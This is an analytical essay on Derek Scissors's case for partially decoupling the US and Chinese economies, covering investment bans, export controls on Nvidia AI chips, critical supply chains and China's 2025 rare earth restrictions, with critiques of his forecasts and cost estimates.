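# Derek Scissors's case for partial decoupling of the US and Chinese economies

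## What Scissors proposes and why

Partial decoupling is a policy of ending some economic ties between the United States and China while keeping the rest. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, made the case for it in a 2020 AEI paper, *Partial Decoupling from China: A Brief Guide*, and has continued to make it in testimony, interviews and commentary. Full decoupling would end all or nearly all trade, investment and technology ties. Engagement would keep those ties broadly open, with exceptions only for narrow security reasons.

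Scissors is the author of the China Global Investment Tracker, AEI's record of Chinese investment overseas, and chief economist of the China Beige Book, a firm that collects its own data on the Chinese economy. He also served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, during the 2022 cycle, according to USCC's *Former Commission Members*. Since 2008, according to USCC's *Derek Scissors Bio* (2024), he has chronicled the end of pro-market reform in China and a resulting slide toward stagnation. He rarely takes Chinese statistics at face value. When China's Ministry of Commerce counted $213 billion of investment leaving the mainland in 2025, Scissors responded in *China’s Nonsense on Investing Overseas* (2026) that most of it had gone to Hong Kong.

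Little of Scissors's programme is law. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China* (2026), he warned in November that Republicans would have near-total failure to show for two years in control of the government unless they passed serious China legislation before the next Congress began.

### The argument

Scissors's case starts from the claim that Chinese companies are not independent of the state. He told O'Brien, in *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling* (2022), that he prefers to call them "non-state" rather than "private". A firm may run its own affairs for years, but once the Ministry of State Security approaches it, its interests are the state's, because it has no courts, press or rights to protect it. The following year, Scissors (2023) told a House subcommittee that Chinese firms "can never refuse" the security ministries, and cited China's National Intelligence Law of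 2017, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work. It follows that any sensitive technology a Chinese firm develops is at the government's disposal.

It is hard to dispute that the Chinese state has the power to take over a private firm's technology, but Scissors offers less evidence that it does so in practice. He told O'Brien that the state would take over a private firm's breakthrough "very quickly", a prediction for which he gave no cases. He also holds that state-owned enterprises innovate less than other firms, so officials who seize a technology may not be able to keep improving it.

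American know-how reaches China through exports, licences to use American patents and designs, and direct investment, where an American company creates a business there or takes a sizeable stake in one. Money also arrives as portfolio investment, the purchase of stocks and bonds without any real say in the company. In Senate testimony, *Limits are Overdue in the US-China Technology Relationship* (2020), Scissors called capital "a partial substitute for technology", since a laboratory that cannot buy a device can, with enough funding, develop its own. Blocking the sale of a technology would therefore be self-defeating if American investors could still finance the Chinese effort to copy it. He told the House in 2023 that while American money and technology flow to China, "fighting Chinese predation is just fighting ourselves". By predation he means subsidies, protected markets and the coerced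 transfer of intellectual property. In late 2026, Scissors and Wong made much the same complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accusing Washington of protecting loopholes for China to exploit while professing to want to win the AI race.

Withholding all this costs money, and Scissors thinks the United States has plenty. American officials often act as if they had little choice but to accept Chinese behaviour, and he told the House that this is false. He offered a comparison "from 30,000 feet", most of it for 2021:

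| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $24.4 trillion | $17.6 trillion |
| National wealth | $146 trillion | $85 trillion |
| Personal income per head | $64,073 | $5,446 |
| Debt outside the financial sector | 278% of GDP | 285% of GDP |
| Currency's share of world foreign reserves | 58.8% | 2.8% |

Allies widen the American lead in wealth. By Scissors's count, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom together add $65 trillion to the American side, compared with $7 trillion for Cambodia, Iran, Laos, Pakistan and Russia combined.

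Since Scissors's table, the gap between American and Chinese GDP has grown from just under $7 trillion to $9 trillion or more, but the ratio has hardly changed. China's economy was 72 percent of the size of America's in the table and is around 70 percent now. Liao (2026), in *4.6% Growth, 107 Trillion Yuan GDP*, reported for the state-run Economic Daily that China's output for the first three quarters of 2026 was 107 trillion yuan, or about $15.9 trillion. At that pace, output for the full year will be somewhat above $21 trillion. American output passed an annual rate of $30 trillion in 2025.

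Changes in wealth probably support the same conclusion, because Chinese households hold so much of their wealth in housing, and home prices have fallen. *Will China continue to track under the radar in 2026?* (2026), an outlook from the Australian investment manager QIC, puts prices of existing homes more than 20 percent below their peak. Ning Zhu, a finance professor in Shanghai quoted in Semafor's *China’s economic challenges*, estimates that property prices have fallen about 40 percent nationwide.

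All of these comparisons use market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for China's lower prices, makes China's GDP larger than America's, and Scissors dismisses the method as "fraudulent". He has a point that it is hard to find one price level for a whole country, but the evidence he cites is less apt. One of his two studies is a time-series test of PPP between the United States and Mexico, which examines how exchange rates follow prices and has little bearing on comparisons of output at common prices. Market rates better measure what China can buy abroad, including advanced technology, but they understate what Beijing can get for its money when it pays engineers at home.

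The United States is wealthy enough to absorb the loss, but the loss would fall on particular firms. In 2020 Scissors named the chip companies Qualcomm, Micron, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices among those that drew 30 percent or more of their revenue from China in one form or another. American-controlled companies in China sold $86 billion of computers and electronics there in 2017.

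Scissors is an economist at a free-market institute, so his support for government intervention calls for a justification. He wrote in *In Need of Direction* (2019) that wariness of intervention is wise, but went on to argue that some supply chains should exclude China. In his Senate testimony, he gave the general rule that profit is a matter for companies, and government should override it only for a broader national interest. Under this rule, officials may block a profitable sale that strengthens the Chinese state, but they should not use diplomacy to help already prosperous American firms earn more in China.

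### Activity over ownership

If every Chinese firm is within the state's reach, an American regulator learns very little from knowing who owns one. Scissors would look at what the company does. In the 2022 interview, he said that a state-owned enterprise that makes a solar-powered car or bus is an acceptable investment ("who cares?"), but a private firm advancing China's biotechnology is not, because its work could become "a potential nightmare for the United States and the world", even if not soon. He would still blacklist a company that was directly harming American foreign policy interests, whatever its line of business.

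The test has a practical advantage over a rule based on ownership, which companies could evade by changing owners. It also fits his advice to the Senate two years earlier to focus less on individual companies such as Huawei and more on whole industries and supply chains. In his view, the Communist Party orders the subsidies, acquisitions and theft, and any one firm is replaceable.

Someone has to decide which activities are dangerous, and that judgment changes over time. By May 2023, Scissors was listing materials and components for electric vehicles among the supply chains Beijing might want to control, and calling Chinese policy on cars mercantilist. The solar bus considered harmless in 2022 is now fairly close to a sector that worries him.

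A second difficulty is that, as Scissors himself testified to the Senate, China can use the foreign exchange it earns from ordinary business to acquire foreign technology. Dollars invested in a bus maker are also foreign exchange. A defender of the test can plausibly reply that money given directly to a biotechnology laboratory does more harm than money that might reach it indirectly. But the test then depends on how much an investment helps, with no clear line between helping and not helping.

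### Is China stagnating?

Scissors has long paired this argument with a forecast of economic stagnation in China. In *China's Great Stagnation*, an essay from about 2016, Blumenthal and Scissors judged stagnation more likely over the following decade than either high growth or collapse. In *Now or Never for the Chinese Economy*, Scissors (2018) called it "all but guaranteed" unless Beijing returned to market reform. He attributes it to debt, ageing and state monopoly. Outstanding credit in China rose by more than 100 percentage points of GDP between the start of the global financial crisis and late 2019, compared with 20 points in the United States. China's median age was about 38 in 2020 and will reach 47 by 2045.

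In March 2020 Scissors told the Senate that Chinese growth below 2 percent within a decade was "a simple trend". Official growth fell from 10.6 percent in 2010 to 6.1 percent in 2019, or half a percentage point a year. At that rate, growth would be about 3.1 percent in 2025 and 2.6 percent in 2026, and would fall below 2 percent in 2028.

Judged by official figures, Scissors is well off the mark on Chinese growth. Asia Times' *Don’t use GDP to judge China’s strength* (2026) gives the government's figure for 2025 as 5 percent, while arguing that China is wasting capital to reach it. Yu reported growth of 4.6 percent for the first nine months of 2026 and 4.5 percent for the third quarter in *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%* (2026). Scissors does not accept these numbers. In *Ways China’s Latest GDP Claim Is . . . Odd* (2026), he wrote that the nine-month figure is unlikely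 to be accurate. His latest long-run outlook, excerpted in the John Locke Foundation's *China’s Growth Could Cease by End of Next Decade*, is expressly a forecast "of reality" and not of official GDP.

Because Scissors rejects China's official growth figures, his forecast has to be checked against outside estimates, and several support it. Rhodium Group, a research firm that builds its own estimates, puts actual growth in 2025 below 3 percent, slowing to around 1 percent late in the year (*China's Economy*, 2025). Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) compares Rhodium's figure with one from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which put fourth-quarter growth at 3.3 percent. If these estimates are right, growth is slowing roughly on the schedule he forecast.

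Others expect Chinese growth to slow more gradually. QIC expects 4.5 percent in 2026 and an average of about 3.5 percent over the coming decade. *Revising down the rise of China*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, projects about 3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent only by 2040. In Pekingnology's *China's economy has finally turned the corner* (2026), the economists Guo Kai and Zhu He make the case for a recovery. Consumer and producer prices are showing signs of steadying, but property is still falling.

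China's economy has slowed, but the size of the slowdown is disputed. Even Rhodium's figures show no full year of stagnation, meaning growth of 1 percent or less, and the decade Blumenthal and Scissors were considering is almost over. Scissors now says, more cautiously, that growth "may persist, but barely", and that a deliberate reflation of property prices could bring several strong years first.

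The cause of the slowdown is debatable too. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, find that China's growth path closely mirrors those of the earlier East Asian miracles, and that a standard growth model reproduces it reasonably well. If so, much of the slowdown is what happens to any country as it catches up, and the end of market reform explains less of it.

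His 2022 claim about technology has held up less well. He told O'Brien that people who thought state investment in technology could power the world's second-largest economy were "living in fantasyland" and that there was "absolutely no evidence" for the idea. He argued that one major innovation can sustain the economy of Israel, with nine million people, for a year, but China needs so many that officials can't direct them all. He granted that the state could succeed at particular goals such as space or machine learning.

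UBS, the Swiss bank, estimates that innovation-driven sectors made up 15 to 20 percent of China's GDP in 2024 and supplied about a quarter of its growth from 2020 to 2024, which helped offset the slump in property. This is evidence, so Scissors's "absolutely none" no longer holds, but it does not refute his claim. Three quarters of the growth came from elsewhere, and his claim rests on the distinction between what officials directed and what companies did on their own, which the UBS estimate does not separate. Foreign demand has also driven much of the recent growth. QIC reports that exports rose almost 24 percent over the year to July 2026, helped by the global AI boom, and Rhodium Group considers the economy dependent on a trade surplus of more than a trillion dollars.

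### Whether the case needs the forecast

Scissors's case for partial decoupling mostly does not depend on how fast China grows. The reach of the security ministries, the usefulness of American capital and the size of American wealth are the same whether China grows at 2 percent or 5. Scissors allowed for this in 2020, when he told senators who doubted the stagnation forecast that China would still rely partly on foreign technology. He has also drawn quite different lessons from the same outlook. In their essay, he and Blumenthal used it to support using American leverage while encouraging Beijing to resume reform. In *China's economy might not be headed toward either ascendancy or decline*, Moore and Scissors (2023) worried that tepid growth would make China a less active partner on financial stability and pandemics.

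If China's economy stagnates, partial decoupling would mean giving up a smaller market, and American allies would do so more readily. But China would also be a weaker rival, so there would be less reason to hurry. Fast Chinese growth would make decoupling harder but more urgent.

China's reliance on foreign technology matters more than growth, and Scissors's view of it has changed. In 2020 he expected the reliance to last, because the Party reserves perhaps two dozen sectors for state monopolies that have little reason to innovate. In *US-China*, Scissors (2026) faults Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for ignoring China's successes in reducing its dependence on the world. If Xi Jinping intends to end that dependence whatever Americans sell, selling gives the US no lasting leverage over China and only helps him end it sooner. China's successes also mean that it loses less each year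 when Washington withholds something.

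## Restricting technology sales and American investment

Export controls ban the sale of certain goods and technologies abroad or require a licence for it, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Both limit China's access to American technology, but neither stops an American fund from paying a Chinese firm to develop the same technology. In *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, testimony to the USCC, Scissors (2024) called this combination "nonsensical". He gave the example of semiconductors, where American taxpayers subsidise production at home while American investors fund production in China and buy shares in state-backed Chinese chip companies.

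He overstated the gap a little when he said there were "no restrictions at all" on such money. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, testified alongside him, and her statement in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) mentions an existing ban on trading the public securities of listed Chinese military-industrial companies. But the ban covered only those companies and did not apply to private deals.

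Scissors's central claim is that capital partly substitutes for technology. The substitution is only partial because money can pay for engineers and years of failed attempts, but it can't buy a machine that nobody will sell. With a trade surplus of more than a trillion dollars, China can fund any laboratory its leaders care about, so losing American capital may slow that laboratory very little.

Kilcrease worries more about what comes with the money, such as business expertise and useful contacts. She therefore thinks venture capital and direct investment matter most, and a pension fund's shares hardly at all. Scissors concedes that portfolio investment is worth less to China dollar for dollar, but he thinks exempting it would be a mistake because there is so much more of it. But much of it never reaches a Chinese company, because someone who buys existing shares pays the previous shareholder.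 The company gains only indirectly, through a higher share price that makes it cheaper to raise funds later.

Scissors is still right that limits on technology and on funding should match, but how much a ban on funding would slow China is much less certain.

### How much American money is in China

Official statistics understate American investment in China because much of it passes through offshore financial centres. Alibaba, for example, is legally a Cayman Islands company, so figures based on legal address count its shares as investment in the Caymans. Treasury's monthly data showed the Caymans as the top recipient of American portfolio investment at the end of 2022, with $2.56 trillion, but Scissors puts the true figure "very near zero".

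Each year the Federal Reserve traces the offshore money to its final destination. The largest is the United States itself, probably for tax reasons, and the second largest is China. By this count Americans held $516 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities in 2016, $1.4 trillion in 2020 and $910 billion in 2022. The uncorrected figures can mislead even a specialist. In March 2020 Scissors cited Treasury's figures for the previous November to the Senate, with $209 billion for the mainland and $171 billion for Hong Kong. The total of $380 billion is well below the corrected figure for 2016.

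Direct investment is smaller and steadier. At the end of 2022, it was $126 billion in mainland China, or $215 billion including Hong Kong, though some of the nearly $700 billion in supposed direct investment in Caribbean islands may also have gone to China.

Holdings can rise because investors send new money or because the shares they already own gain value. Scissors acknowledged that share prices affect the figures. Alibaba alone lost $570 billion of market value after its 2020 peak. He still concluded that large sums had gone in and come out again, because holdings moved much more than the Shanghai index. From the end of 2016 to the end of 2020, American holdings rose 166 percent while the index rose barely 10 percent. Over the next two years, holdings fell 34 percent and the index fell 11 percent.

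Shanghai share prices are a poor guide to the value of American holdings, because Americans held a great deal of Alibaba and Tencent, which trade in New York and Hong Kong. The MSCI China index, which includes both companies, roughly doubled over the first period and lost about 40 percent over the second. Price changes could therefore explain around half of the rise in holdings and all of the fall. Americans probably sent a lot of new money to China before 2020, but the evidence that they withdrew it afterwards is weak.

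### What Scissors would have Congress do

The first step is better data, which Scissors had already called for in a 2023 AEI report, *What to Do About American Investment in China*. Treasury publishes no breakdown by sector, so outsiders cannot tell whether money invested before 2020 paid for "surveillance or shoes". In his 2024 testimony, Scissors asked Congress to require annual figures for portfolio investment by sector, corrected for offshore centres, with quarterly updates of the total. Commerce would publish figures for direct investment in more detailed sectors.

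Scissors would then have Congress write a short list of three to six critical sectors into law and review it every two to four years. In those sectors, the law would ban all American investment that might assist China, wherever the American and Chinese parties were located. He wants a short list because Congress has struggled to agree on which sectors are critical, and waiting for a complete list would mean more delay.

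If Congress can't agree on even a short list, Scissors would have the investment ban cover every activity for which the government had denied an export licence in the past five years, or in which CFIUS had barred a foreign investment in the past ten. Congress would not have to settle on a list, but the ban would depend on decisions by the executive branch, whose resolve he distrusts. If an administration began approving licences for a technology it used to refuse, that technology could drop out of the ban five years later.

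The bans would apply to technologies rather than named firms, reflecting Scissors's view that a company's activity matters more than its owner. The Chinese state can move assets from a sanctioned company to another one. For the same reason, he sees little use in the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports are restricted. Kilcrease agrees that lists are slow, since each entry requires long analysis, but would keep them for cases where the government knows that a particular firm is acting against American interests. Their positions are closer than they sound, since Scissors also supports listing some entities by name. He would put Chinese entities that repeatedly misrepresent themselves on Treasury's main sanctions list.

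To enforce the restrictions, Scissors would treat deliberate evasion as a crime for anyone involved, whatever their nationality. Repeated accidental breaches would bring a fine equal to the largest offending transaction. He told the commission that without painful penalties, the United States "should just stop pretending" that the issue is serious.

### Who should be in charge

Scissors wants a statute because a later president can cancel an executive order or decline to enforce it. Kilcrease agrees, and adds that emergency powers are a poor basis for a permanent programme.

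Scissors and Kilcrease disagree about which department should run the investment restrictions. Scissors would accept a licensing system in place of flat bans only if the Defense Department had the main authority. He argues that Treasury prefers capital to flow freely and had spent three years discussing restrictions without collecting the basic data. He expects no better from Commerce. Putting Defense in charge would also make clear that the purpose is not economic. Kilcrease prefers Treasury because it chairs CFIUS, administers sanctions and knows how to follow money across borders.

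Her argument is about competence, because Defense would have to build much of the financial expertise that Treasury already has. He is concerned with motive, and expertise is of limited use in an agency whose officials don't want to apply it. A flat ban would leave officials fewer decisions to make, so the choice of agency would matter less, and that is probably the better reason for preferring a ban.

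### What a ban would cost

Scissors argued that investors would lose little, even in a case he considered absurdly pessimistic. He estimated that if the government had barred half of the 2017–2020 increase in American holdings, and investors had lost three percentage points of yield on that money, the loss would have been not much more than $3 billion a year.

That figure covers only one year's increase in holdings. Holdings rose by about $884 billion over the four years, an average of $221 billion a year. Half of that average is about $110 billion, and 3 percent of $110 billion is $3.3 billion. But by the end of 2020, the ban would have kept out half of the whole increase, or $442 billion, and the loss would have been about $13 billion a year.

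His conclusion still holds after the correction, since $13 billion is about 0.05 percent of American GDP, a trivial amount for the country. The three-point assumption is less far-fetched than he thought, because MSCI's Chinese index beat the S&P 500 by about that much each year from 2017 to 2020, but investors who stayed in lost the whole advantage in the next two years. He is clearly right about long-run returns. The Shanghai index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while the S&P 500 rose from 1,100 to 5,000.

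Lost returns are only part of the cost, however. American companies' majority-owned affiliates in China had sales of $376 billion in 2017, and Scissors admits that a small cut in direct investment now could lead to substantial lost sales later. He replies that Beijing intends to displace these firms anyway, and predicts that new American investment in Chinese semiconductors could fall to zero by 2027 without any ban. He also expects shares in exposed American companies to recover within a year, but gives no evidence. The calculation excludes Chinese retaliation, which could easily cost more than $13 billion.

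### What became law

President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in August 2023. Scissors predicted that it would take effect in 2025 and accomplish "almost nothing". Treasury's rules did take effect in January 2025. They covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, but exempted publicly traded securities.

In December 2025 Congress put a broader version into statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as part of the annual defence authorisation law. It added hypersonics and high-performance computing, and gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules.

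| | Scissors's design | The 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute |
| Scope | Three to six critical sectors | Five technology areas |
| Stocks and bonds | Included | Publicly traded securities exempt |
| Method | Ban on all investment that may assist China | Bans on some deals, notification of others |
| Lead agency | Defense, if there is licensing | Treasury |

As written, the act is close to what Scissors asked for, but it still lets Americans buy common stock, which made up most of the $910 billion. The act evidently did not satisfy him, since he issued his warning to Republicans eleven months after it passed.

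### Export controls and foreign sellers

Scissors's main complaint about export controls is that the government is slow to use them. Congress passed new guidelines in the summer of 2018 with support from both parties. Scissors told the Senate that twenty months later, the Commerce Department had drafted regulations for only one technology. He also objected that the Entity List restricted only exports from the United States, so it encouraged companies to move production abroad. Commerce closed part of that gap later in 2020, when it extended its rules on Huawei to foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

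Another complaint is that Commerce waits for allies. Scissors (2023) told the House that if the United States does not stand up to China, even at a cost, "no one else will". The usual objection is that a country acting alone only shifts business to foreign competitors. Kilcrease applies this objection to investment, arguing that restrictions by the United States alone would hurt American competitiveness and have no meaningful effect on Chinese technology.

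The strength of this argument depends on what foreigners can supply. A handful of companies in a few allied countries dominate advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington imposed sweeping semiconductor controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own equipment exports the following year. American action brought these allies along, which is decent evidence for imposing restrictions before allies agree to join.

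Money is much easier for China to replace than equipment, because China has capital of its own and any rich country can supply more. Scissors knows this, and told the Senate in 2020 that Washington must press its allies not to fund firms pursuing restricted technology, with "possibly a clear and consistent threat". But he can't count on allies to follow as they did on equipment, where a few companies held the key products.

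### AI chips

The administration, not Congress, has decided which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, and its decisions have moved away from Scissors's position. In 2025 the government allowed sales of the H20, a chip weaker than Nvidia's best, and took a 15 percent cut, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Early in 2026 it approved the more powerful H200 on conditions that included adequate supply in the United States, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia still may not sell its most advanced chips to China.

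In November 2026 Nvidia itself stopped shipping the H200 to China. It did so after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal, and before he returned 11 days later. Officials have cited the scandal in calling for tighter controls, but it has no bearing on whether Huang's argument for selling is right.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wants to sell to China within those limits. He argues that if Nvidia stays out, Huawei gets a protected home market to grow in, and Chinese developers learn to do without American products. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar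 case.

Scissors replied in November that Xi already intends to make China less dependent on the world, and has had some success. An article in Just Security had explained a year earlier why chip sales would not create lasting dependence. A chip is a one-off purchase, unlike electricity from a utility, so the seller has no hold over the buyer after the sale. Chinese developers can use Nvidia's software today and add domestic tools on top of it until they can switch. CNAS (2025), summarising the article, noted that American AI labs had begun to move away from Nvidia's products without political pressure.

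China's conduct supports Scissors's argument. In 2025 its regulators pressed domestic companies not to buy the H20, an American chip, even though Washington had cleared it for sale. This indicates that Beijing will not let its industry become dependent on American chips.

Huang's point about Huawei is harder to dismiss, and Scissors's own testimony partly supports it. Scissors told the House in 2023 that assured revenue from a protected home market had become the biggest subsidy Beijing gives its firms, and an American export ban adds to that protection. He can answer that Beijing would shut Nvidia out anyway once Huawei could meet demand, so the ban only makes this happen sooner.

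For now, Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The same paper rates Nvidia's H200 far better for training AI than any other chip available in China. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* forecasts that China will not make a chip as good as the H100 until the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia did. Huawei's output is also uncertain, because outsiders don't know how many of its earlier chips came from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and how many came from TSMC in Taiwan in breach of the controls.

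These estimates support a ban more than Scissors's own emphasis on Chinese success does. If China already had enough good chips, withholding Nvidia's would achieve little. A ban is most useful while China is determined to become independent but still far from it, as seems to be the case now. The lag also weakens Huang's argument in the short run, because if Huawei can sell every chip its suppliers make, keeping Nvidia out does not increase Huawei's output. Over a longer period, Huang may well be right, because the guaranteed sales would help pay for new factories.

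Smuggling can also weaken any ban. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department was investigating possible export violations involving Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He left open whether one customer, Megaspeed, had diverted chips, and said no company can stop smuggling alone. Scissors's demand for criminal penalties therefore seems at least as important as the choice of which chips to ban.

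## Moving critical supply chains and keeping other trade

Limits on technology and investment reduce what China gets from the United States, while moving supply chains reduces American dependence on goods that are hard to get outside China. Scissors told O'Brien in 2022 that this was not his personal priority, but that Washington should still move "three or four" chains out of China, not thirty. China would have no part in them at any stage. He named medical supplies and equipment, and active pharmaceutical ingredients, the chemicals that make a drug work. He did not think low-end semiconductors were critical.

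A year later Scissors told the House that the United States should start with even less and "completely shut China out of just one chain", perhaps pharmaceuticals. He complained that Congress had failed to say which chains mattered most, while the Biden administration had named too many and then done little. He also has an economic reason for a short list, which he set out at length in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (Scissors 2025). Once the government helps one industry, the others ask why it won't help them. He thinks that supporting four industries can be reasonable, but that supporting forty undermines a market economy.

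### How his list changed

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug ingredients | Move some production to the US | Remove China | Dependence "disturbing" |
| Rare earths and magnets | Weak evidence of a threat | Not named | Remove China |
| Low-end chips | Not singled out | Not critical | Tariffs or quotas on Chinese chips |

In his 2019 essay, Scissors had a much broader target and wanted large parts of the consumer electronics industry to leave China. China had earned about $1.6 trillion net from trade with the United States since spring 2014, yet its foreign reserves had fallen by $850 billion. He concluded that American customers were paying for Chinese construction and acquisitions abroad. He also argued that assembling goods in China for sale to Americans gave Beijing leverage to demand their technology. Both arguments applied to consumer electronics, the largest part of the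 trade.

By 2022, Scissors was asking which goods Americans could not do without. That test is better for producing a short list than a rule based on Chinese earnings, which has no obvious limit because every import earns China dollars.

Drug ingredients pass the newer test easily. Adulterated heparin, a blood thinner, killed dozens of people in 2008, and Scissors worried that Beijing might use medicines to pressure the American military. He could not trace the source of a common estimate that China makes 40 percent of the world's drug ingredients. He considered the secrecy itself a reason to leave China, since it matters far more for medicine than for shoes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) also lists drug ingredients among the sectors where American dependence is high or could soon be.

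Scissors changed his mind most about rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many other products. In 2019 he dismissed the threat because a "purported" Chinese embargo against Japan in 2010 had done little harm, as buyers found substitutes, and because American imports in 2018 came to only $160 million. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022), from the year he served on the commission, listed rare earths among the most critical supply chains. By 2025 he was calling them the leading example of dependence on China, and he traced Beijing's predatory behaviour to the same dispute with Japan. His mistake in 2019 was to judge the danger by the value of imports, because a carmaker can't finish a car without magnets even though they are a tiny fraction of its cost.

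Scissors's view of low-end chips changed less than the table suggests. In 2025 he still thought they were easier to make than advanced chips and so needed less help before a crisis. But China was now exporting them in large quantities, and American companies such as Texas Instruments were using federal subsidies to build plants to make them. Tariffs would protect those plants, but this comes uncomfortably close to the pattern he warns about, in which one intervention creates demand for the next.

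In his 2023 testimony, Scissors listed semiconductor materials and packaging among the supply chains Beijing might want to control. He cited "Breaking China's Hold", an essay he and Dan Blumenthal published in The Atlantic in December 2022.

### Where production would go

In 2022 Scissors said critical supply chains could move to the United States, its treaty allies or its free-trade partners. Production at home is the safest from foreign pressure, but it is expensive and needs workers, land and steady demand. In 2019 he wanted some drug ingredients made at home as insurance. Treaty allies such as Japan and Germany have advanced industry and are more likely to keep supplying in a war. Production is cheaper in poorer partner countries. His 2019 essay suggested Mexico, India, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, where he expected production to cost only somewhat more than in China. Of these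 five, only Mexico had a free-trade agreement with the United States and only the Philippines was a treaty ally, so a strict reading of his 2022 categories would exclude India, Vietnam and Indonesia.

By 2025 Scissors cared less about where a factory was than about whether it used Chinese inputs. Ireland supplied more than a third of American pharmaceutical imports in 2024, but it needs Chinese chemicals and also buys from India, which gets its chemicals from China too. Buying medicine from a friendly country therefore does little to reduce dependence on China unless that country also changes its suppliers.

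Scissors said in 2019 that a policy to move chains must outlast one administration, treat China clearly worse than other producers and use more than tariffs. His 2025 report turned this into a programme:

- The government designates strategic sectors under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it steer industry for national defence. It guarantees lasting demand and waives federal environmental review.
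- Companies that use Chinese supply in those sectors pay a tax penalty, which rises until the practice is prohibitively expensive.
- Foreign goods with Chinese participation face high tariffs, while partners that replace Chinese supply pay none.
- Subsidies for the whole chain come last, if they are still necessary.

Scissors prefers a domestic tax to a tariff partly because politicians find the tax easier to remove once a company complies. Its weak point is enforcement, because officials would have to know where the chemicals in an Irish pill came from, and Scissors himself complains that nobody can get reliable information from China about the drug trade.

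Scissors cites the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants, as proof that such intervention can work. Annual spending on building computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. He doesn't assume other industries would respond equally well. They would need long-term demand, experienced firms with money to invest, trained workers, usable land and existing technical skill.

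### The rare earth restrictions of 2025

China mines about 60 percent of the world's rare earths, refines more than 90 percent and makes close to 90 percent of finished permanent magnets, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing put export controls on seven of the 17 rare earths (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, *Minerals, Magnets, and Military Capability*, 2025). The controls also covered permanent magnets.

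The two governments agreed to a 90-day truce in Geneva on 12 May, but Chinese officials were slow to issue export licences. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week that month because it lacked magnets. American manufacturers continued to shut down production after the truce, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Some European firms stopped work too. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests that Beijing may have meant this as a warning to Europe not to join Washington.

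The United States retaliated by freezing sales of jet engines, which China could not buy elsewhere, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Rare Earths Are the Key to Winning the China-U.S. Trade War*. In June, China resumed rare earth exports, and in exchange the United States resumed exports of engines, software and ethanol and agreed to keep admitting Chinese students.

In October China imposed stricter rules that covered foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi suspended the restrictions for a year at the end of that month. Before the suspension ran out, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that renewed controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

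Supplies to American buyers did not return to normal during the truces. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* gives the example of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat. China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before the restrictions and 17 tons between April and December 2025. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, yttrium was still among the shortages China promised to address.

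Washington has responded with much of what Scissors recommends. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in federal commitments, including a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California. The Defense Department also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, so that subsidised Chinese output can't drive it out of business. But American production in 2025 covered only a third of US consumption of rare earth compounds and metals, and China supplied roughly half. From January 2027, Washington will bar defence manufacturers from using Chinese rare earths or magnets, though CSIS doubts they can meet that deadline.

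Scissors called the magnet dispute "a comparatively minor illustration" of what China could do. He criticized the carmakers for leaving themselves open to coercion over a cheap part and then considering moving production to China to get it. He thought this looked more like an "abusive relationship" than free trade.

TIME's *How to Win the Economic War with China* (2025) puts more of the blame on Washington, identifying Trump's 145 percent tariffs as the pivotal moment, after which Beijing gained the upper hand. The tariffs did set off the restrictions. But from 2023 on, China had already restricted exports of gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and tungsten, as CSIS's *The Consequences of China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions* points out, so milder tariffs might only have delayed the problem.

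Japan's experience partly supports moving early. Japan began investing in foreign rare earth projects in 2011 and put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner. Lynas did not produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, a heavy rare earth product, until May 2025, when it became the first company outside China to do so. The early start gave Japan more options, but the country was still vulnerable when China restricted exports to it again in 2026.

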